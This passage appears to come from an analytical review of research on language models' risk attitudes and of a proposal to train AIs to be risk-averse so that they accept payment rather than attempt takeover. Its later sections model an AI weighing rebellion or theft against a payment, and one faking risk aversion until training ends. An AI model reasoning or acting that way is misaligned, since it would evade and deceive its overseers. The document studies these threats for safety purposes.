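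The drone task has further problems. The wind pushes the drone horizontally, so vertical moves don't correct for it and may instead be a way around walls or a sign of poor navigation. Models also rated the danger after flying, so the flight's outcome could affect their ratings. A model that crashed often might rate the environment as dangerous because of its own poor flying, and the curve would then make it look reckless.

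### Rankings with and without Grok 4

Sun and colleagues base their case for a general risk attitude mainly on how the models rank from most cautious to most aggressive in each task. In both the triage and investment tasks, the order was Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3 Max and GPT 5.2. In the drone task, Grok 4 was the most aggressive, and the other five stayed in the same order.

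*Kendall's W* measures agreement between rankings on a scale from 0 to 1. Without Grok 4, W is 1.00, with a reported p-value of 0.017. With all six models, W is about 0.62, and the same approximate test gives a p-value of about 0.10. The risk sensitivities did not keep a stable order across tasks.

Leaving out a model after seeing the results exaggerates the agreement between the rankings, but it can't explain all of that agreement here. If the rankings were random, the chance that they would match perfectly after removing just one of the six models is at most 1 in 2,400. Something about the other five models is probably stable across tasks. But one of the six went from the most aggressive to the most cautious, so measuring only its flying would have led to bad predictions about its other decisions.

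The stable trait could be the way each model uses the danger scale. Suppose two models make identical decisions, choosing category 5 in safer situations and category 1 in more dangerous ones. They switch in the same situation, but the first model rates its danger at 50 and the second at 70. The area under the curve is 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 1 = 3.0 for the first model and 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.8 for the second. The second model looks more aggressive only because it gives higher danger ratings. If it does so in every task, it will also rank as more aggressive in every task.

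Asking models for the probability of a definite event would reduce this problem. For example, researchers could ask how likely a simulated patient is to need life-saving treatment within an hour, then compare the answers with what happens in the simulation. Models could still misreport their beliefs, but their numbers would have a common meaning.

Sun and colleagues find that the models occupy a narrow part of the range of human risk attitudes, and suggest that training has pushed them towards an average. But six models will usually cover a narrower range than 100 people, even if both groups are drawn from the same distribution. For a normal distribution, the expected range is about 2.5 standard deviations for six draws and 5 for 100. People also had at most 15 minutes for each task. If they completed fewer trials than the models, their estimates would be noisier and therefore more spread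 out.

### Capability and risk attitude

Sun and colleagues also claim that capability and risk attitude are "empirically orthogonal", or unrelated, because models with similar scores on standard benchmarks have different risk attitudes. This shows at most that capability doesn't completely determine risk attitude. The two could still be related, just as height and weight are related even though people of the same height have different weights.

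Six models are too few to establish that capability and measured risk attitude are unrelated. Even if their correlation in this sample were exactly zero, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about −0.81 to 0.81. More capable models could be much more cautious than less capable ones, or much less cautious, and a sample this small could easily miss the difference.

Differences in how models use the danger scale could also hide a real relationship or create a false one. If more capable models gave lower danger ratings for the same situations, they would look more cautious even if they made the same decisions. In the drone task, capability can affect the decision measure directly, because a better navigator may need fewer vertical moves to get around the walls. To test the claim, researchers would need many more models, a separate measure of each model's skill at the task, and gambles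 with the same odds and payoffs for every model.

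## Whether an AI agent's caution reflects preference or lack of skill

If a model declines a favourable gamble because it miscalculated, more time to think should lead it to accept. Three reasoning models took Jarne Ornia and colleagues' $10 gamble only when told to think at length, so their refusals were probably mistakes.

But more reasoning may also change what a model is trying to do. If it treats the gamble as a textbook exercise, it may pick the option with the highest average payoff because that is usually the expected answer in such exercises.

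### Models trained to reason

In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 language models and 360 people choices based on three pairs of gambles. They varied the order of the options, whether the payoffs were gains or losses, and whether the model had to explain its choice. Some versions stated the odds, while others showed a history of 20 or 100 past payoffs.

The models fell into two groups. The reasoning models GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose much as an agent that maximises its average payoff would, with correlations of 0.86 or more. For leading conversational models such as GPT-4.1, the correlations were below 0.5. Changing the order, the framing or the request for an explanation strongly affected the conversational models but had little effect on the reasoning models. The order doesn't change what the agent might receive, so a preference about money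 can't explain a response to it. At least some of the conversational models' departures from maximising average payoff are therefore errors.

Among open models that came in two versions, the versions trained in mathematical reasoning were also closer to the benchmark. This fits with lack of skill causing the departures, but the training may also have taught models that the average payoff is the right answer. More mathematics did not always help, since models were typically closest to the benchmark when they gave a one-sentence explanation and further from it when they gave a mathematical one.

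An agent that is told the odds of a gamble knows them, but one that sees only past outcomes has to estimate them and may be wrong. In one of Ge and colleagues' illustrations, a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of $100 paid out in 15 of 20 past rounds. An agent that takes this record at face value believes the chance is 75 per cent, and an observer who uses the true figure may conclude that the agent likes risk. All the leading models moved away from the benchmark when they saw histories, and the conversational ones moved much further.

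Ge and colleagues also fitted prospect theory to the choices, but when every payoff was a loss, they could not estimate loss aversion separately from consistency, which is how sensitive choices are to value. Doubling the weight on losses and halving consistency leaves every choice probability the same. An observer who fixed consistency in advance could therefore mistake a more consistent model for a more loss-averse one.

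### Betting at stated odds

The Cambridge Gambling Task measures how well a player reads the odds separately from how much they choose to risk. The player sees ten red and blue boxes, one of which hides a coin, then guesses the colour of that box and decides how much to bet on the guess. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025), Li, Zhang and colleagues gave this task to five models and 120 people.

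The models almost always picked the more common colour, even when the split was six to four, and did so more reliably than people. The models that bet little could therefore still identify the likelier colour. Gemini 1.5 Pro typically bet under 30 per cent and GPT-4o under 50 per cent, while o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 bet around 90 per cent at every split. Li and colleagues fitted a statistical model with separate parameters for risk aversion, probability distortion, choice consistency and colour bias. They estimated that GPT-4o and Gemini were more risk-averse than people, and that the other three AI models were less risk-averse.

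Li and colleagues describe those three as strongly risk-seeking, but an agent that cares only about its average score would also bet as much as it can at every split. Bets of 90 per cent are therefore not evidence that o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which had the highest scores, like risk.

GPT-4o's moderate bets are hard to explain by a fixed risk attitude. An agent with exponential utility and a chance p of picking the right colour does best by staking

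s = ln(p/(1 − p)) / (2α)

The agent should bet 5.4 times as much at nine to one as at six to four, unless it reaches the betting limit. People's bets rose sharply with the odds, but GPT-4o's changed much less. GPT-4o may have followed a rule such as betting a moderate share whatever the odds, which could look like risk aversion in the fit. The probability parameter is also hard to interpret. All five models appeared to exaggerate the odds more than people did, but an agent that judged the odds accurately would also choose the likelier colour every time.

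### Caution at the poker table

Poker players must also judge their own chances. In *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026) had six models play no-limit Texas Hold'em. They measured how often each model chose to put chips into a hand and how often it raised in the first round of betting. When playing against copies of themselves, the three most cautious models chose to put chips into about 18 to 23 per cent of hands, while GPT-5.4 did so in about 45 per cent.

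These differences were larger than the variation between a model's own sessions, so noise can't explain them. Most models also behaved similarly at tables with all six models, so the opponents' style is an unlikely explanation. But the experiment does not separate risk attitude from belief or skill, because Rong and colleagues did not ask the models for their chances of winning or compare their play with an optimal strategy. A model that folds often may dislike risk, underrate its cards or play well. Rong and colleagues fitted no risk parameter, but anyone who uses the share of hands a model enters to measure its risk attitude will mistake errors in judging cards for part of that attitude.

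At the mixed tables, GPT-5.4 won 31 per cent of all hands and Gemini 3.1 Pro won 8 per cent. This doesn't show that Gemini's caution was a mistake, because a player who enters more hands also loses more of them, and the published results include the average size of a win but not of a loss.

Rong and colleagues then raised the big blind, the larger of the two forced bets, from 10 to 200 chips while every player still started with 1,000. Five models entered fewer hands as the blind rose, while Gemini's play hardly changed. The researchers interpret this as adaptation to risk. But the forced bets also go into the pot, and a starting stack now covers only five big blinds instead of 100, so the best strategy changes even for a player who cares only about average chips. Multiplying the stacks and blinds by the same factor would be a better test, because it leaves that player's best strategy unchanged.

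Most models became more cautious when they had a smaller stack than their opponents. The best strategy changes here too, because a player can't lose more than its stack.

### Learning where the danger is

Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, estimated risk preference together with learning. Their agents chose among nine locations. Location x paid x² points, but the more distant locations carried a higher chance of an attack that cost 10 points, and agents had to learn these chances from experience. The fitted model gives location x a value of

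V(x) × x^(2θ) − (1 − V(x)) × 10^θ

where V(x) is the learned chance of being safe and θ below 1 means risk aversion. Other parameters describe how quickly the agent learns and how far it applies a lesson from one location to others.

Llama-3.3-70B averaged θ = 0.65, compared with 0.74 for 764 people. Because the fit estimates learning separately, differences in learning speed need not appear as differences in risk preference. But the fit assumes that every agent starts with the same beliefs and has the same choice noise. At the assumed starting beliefs, an agent with θ = 0.65 does best at location 4 and a risk-neutral one at location 6. A risk-neutral agent that initially thought attacks were 40 per cent more likely would also choose location 4. It would then learn little about the more distant locations, and its pessimism could appear as risk aversion in the fit. If one agent chooses more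 consistently than another, the other parameters have to account for the difference.

Despite its caution, the model earned 11.6 points per trial when it was not given a character to play, compared with 11.4 for people. But it could have earned more by taking more risk. It earned 14.7 when instructed to act as a risk-seeking character and 7.7 as a risk-averse one. The fitted θ was 1.40 for the risk-seeking character and 0.33 for the risk-averse one, although the underlying model was the same. This is some evidence that θ measures attitude to risk, but the instructions may also have changed how likely the model thought attacks were. The comparison also doesn't show whether the θ of 0.65 found without a character reflects a preference.

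### Paying an AI not to rebel

The source of an AI's caution matters for a proposal to make advanced AI safer. In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill argue that developers should try to train AIs to be risk-averse about resources such as money and computing power. An AI that turned out to have harmful goals might then prefer to cooperate for a modest payment rather than gamble on taking over. If it were risk-neutral and thought it had an even chance of taking over, it would demand more than half the universe to cooperate.

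In their main example, the AI has exponential utility with α = 0.01 per dollar. It thinks it has a 50 per cent chance of a successful rebellion, which would bring almost unlimited resources, and that failure would leave it with nothing. It sees a 51 per cent chance that humans will pay what they promise. Since its utility can never exceed 1, rebelling is worth 0.5, and it cooperates for a payment x if

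0.51 × (1 − exp(−0.01x)) > 0.5

This requires exp(−0.01x) to be below 1/51, so x must be above 100 × ln 51, or about $393.20. An offer of $394 is enough. The table shows how the answer changes with the AI's belief about its chance of success.

| Believed chance of successful rebellion | Payment needed |
|---|---|
| 40% | $153 |
| 45% | $214 |
| 49% | $324 |
| 50% | $393 |
| 50.9% | $623 |
| 51% or more | No payment is enough |

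If the AI believes rebellion has a 52 per cent chance of success, rebelling is worth 0.52 to it, while even an infinite payment at 51 per cent odds is worth only 0.51, so no increase in the offer can make up for that belief. A larger offer can make up for a mistake about the AI's risk attitude, because the required payment is inversely proportional to α. Raising the offer tenfold to $3,940 would be enough for an AI with a tenth of the assumed α. For an AI with the assumed α, the same increase only raises the highest chance of success it can assign to rebellion and still prefer the payment from 50 per cent to just under 51.

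Money can also offset an AI's impatience. Forethought calculates that $394 today is equivalent to a wage of about 10 cents a day if the AI discounts future payments by 10 per cent a year, or about $1.08 a day if it discounts them by 100 per cent a year.

Overconfidence is harder to deal with. The models in Barkan and colleagues' contract experiment overestimated their chances of success, and an AI that similarly overestimated its chances of rebelling successfully might attempt a rebellion that would probably fail. Developers would have to change its beliefs, for example by building a record of honouring payments or by making it suspect that an apparent opportunity is a test.

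An AI may also cooperate only because it lacks the skill to rebel. A risk-neutral AI that is sure it would fail accepts a small payment, just as the AI with α = 0.01 does. If both later become capable enough to have an even chance of success, the risk-averse AI still accepts $394, but the risk-neutral one does not. Forethought acknowledges that payment may not restrain extremely powerful AIs, because they could be too confident of success. The authors reply that developers could make deals with earlier, less powerful AIs and use their help to align later ones.

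Offering a gamble with stated odds would tell these two AIs apart before they could rebel. The AI with α = 0.01 prefers a sure $40 to an even chance of $100 or nothing, because it values the gamble at about $38. The risk-neutral AI takes the gamble. But this test works only if an AI's choices in small gambles predict its choices in very large ones.

### Training at low stakes and testing at high stakes

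In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) tested this on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. They used low-stakes gambles to make it choose as an agent with α = 0.01 would, then offered it hypothetical gambles with astronomically large payoffs. The model could choose a safe option, called Cooperate, or a riskier one that paid more on average.

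| Method | How it works | Chose Cooperate at astronomical stakes |
|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | The model imitates 1,000 worked answers | About 70% |
| Tie training | The same, but 300 of the questions have equally good best options | About 70% |
| Direct preference optimisation | The model learns from 600 pairs of answers to favour the risk-averse one | 52% |
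| Activation steering | Researchers adjust the model's internal activity as it answers | 39% |

Zhang and colleagues found similar effects in four other models. They conclude that the training carries over to high stakes, but not consistently enough to be a reliable safeguard.

Choosing Cooperate at enormous stakes is weak evidence of the intended utility function, because a much simpler rule can give the same answers. In one benchmark question, the first option has a 0.14 chance of losing $70,000 and otherwise wins $28,000. The second has a 0.22 chance of the same loss and otherwise wins $890,000. At α = 0.01, a loss of $70,000 is so bad that only its probability matters. A model that always picked the option with the smaller chance of loss would answer correctly without taking the prizes into account, and the same rule would carry over to any scale.

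The benchmark partly guards against models that always choose the safest option by including questions where that option is wrong. These questions represent an AI that steals a small amount instead of waiting for a larger but less certain payment. In Forethought's example, the AI can steal $10 with a 99 per cent chance of success or cooperate for a 51 per cent chance of $394. It cooperates if its risk-aversion coefficient, α, is 0.01, but steals if α is above about 0.07. A model that always chose the most certain gain would also steal.

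### Changing the form of the question

A model could still have learned to recognise one kind of question. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* by changing the form of the task. The model had to make the choice as part of a larger piece of work, act through a software tool, interpret words such as "likely" in place of numbers, or divide a budget without a list of options. Thornley co-wrote both this study and the original one.

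The researchers compared Zhang and colleagues' training methods with one that teaches a general character. They wrote descriptions of a risk-averse agent, such as "I am risk-averse, not timid", and trained each model to answer open-ended questions as it would when given the description. This training included no two-option menus with numerical odds.

On two Qwen models, the best character-trained versions chose the risk-averse option 90 and 95 per cent of the time in the altered tasks, while the versions trained on benchmark questions did so 46 to 57 per cent of the time. When given no list of options, the benchmark-trained versions often answered in the format they had learned and put the whole budget into the gamble, which suggests that they had partly learned an answer pattern. But on two Gemma models, training on benchmark questions worked as well as character training or better, so it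 does not always produce such a narrow habit. The Qwen comparison is also somewhat biased towards character training, because it uses the best of twelve descriptions.

Success in new formats does not show that a model has learned the right degree of risk aversion. Dhoot and colleagues also offered gambles close to the point where an agent with α = 0.01 would be indifferent. The larger character-trained Gemma model answered these without calculating and was too cautious every time. It seems to have learned to be cautious in general.

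Character training also increased all four models' stated preference for immediate rewards. If a trained model turns down an uncertain, delayed payment, an observer can't assume that risk aversion is the reason.

### Whether training changes the preference

A risk-averse AI might reason its way back to risk neutrality. Forethought replies that exponential utility is consistent with the axioms of expected-utility theory, and that the prospect of many independent repetitions of a gamble gives an agent with this utility function no added reason to accept it. Reflection would therefore give the agent no obvious reason to change. This reply applies only if the AI's caution is a preference. If the caution comes from a miscalculation or a learned answer pattern, further thought may well remove it.

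Forethought also considers whether the training might work by making the AI worse at reasoning. An AI will be risk-neutral about money if it wants as many paperclips as possible on average, knows that each extra dollar buys the same number, and chooses whatever best serves its goal. Training that makes it risk-averse must therefore change its goal, its beliefs about what money can buy, or its rationality. Forethought conjectures that the goal is most likely to change, because an AI with false beliefs or poor reasoning would do badly in the rest of its training. This argument is less convincing for errors that affect only choices between gambles, since they may barely reduce the AI's performance on other tasks.

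An AI could also keep its goal and pretend to be risk-averse until training ended. Forethought accepts that this would defeat the proposal but thinks it less likely than with other training targets, partly because risk aversion seems quick to teach. It cites an experiment in which GPT-4o learned to make risk-averse choices from 32 examples, though a superficial answer pattern might be just as quick to learn.

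Training on gambles with stated odds has another limit, which the authors acknowledge. An AI might be cautious at a roulette table, where the odds are clear, but not when it has to estimate the odds of a rebellion. They therefore suggest paying AIs real money during ordinary training. In a one-step task where the AI starts with nothing, a reward of r would earn a payment of

P = −(1/α) ln(1 − βr)

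where β sets the size of the payments. With α = 0.01 and β = 0.5, a reward of 1 earns about $69, while an even chance of 0.5 or 1.5 earns about $29 or $139, which averages $84. The average reward is the same in both cases, so training treats them as equally good, just as an agent with α = 0.01 would. The trainer doesn't need to know what odds the AI has in mind, because the payments depend on actual results.

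The method cannot reveal an AI's attitude to risk if a task has only two possible rewards, as with a match that can only be won or lost. One proposed solution is to let the AI bet on its own success in such tasks.

Under payments of this kind, an AI that ignores the money and pursues only reward cannot be distinguished by its behavior from one that is risk-averse about money, because expected reward and the expected utility of the payments rank every policy in the same order. To tell them apart, an observer would have to offer payments that do not depend on reward and see whether the AI still chose as an agent with α = 0.01 would.
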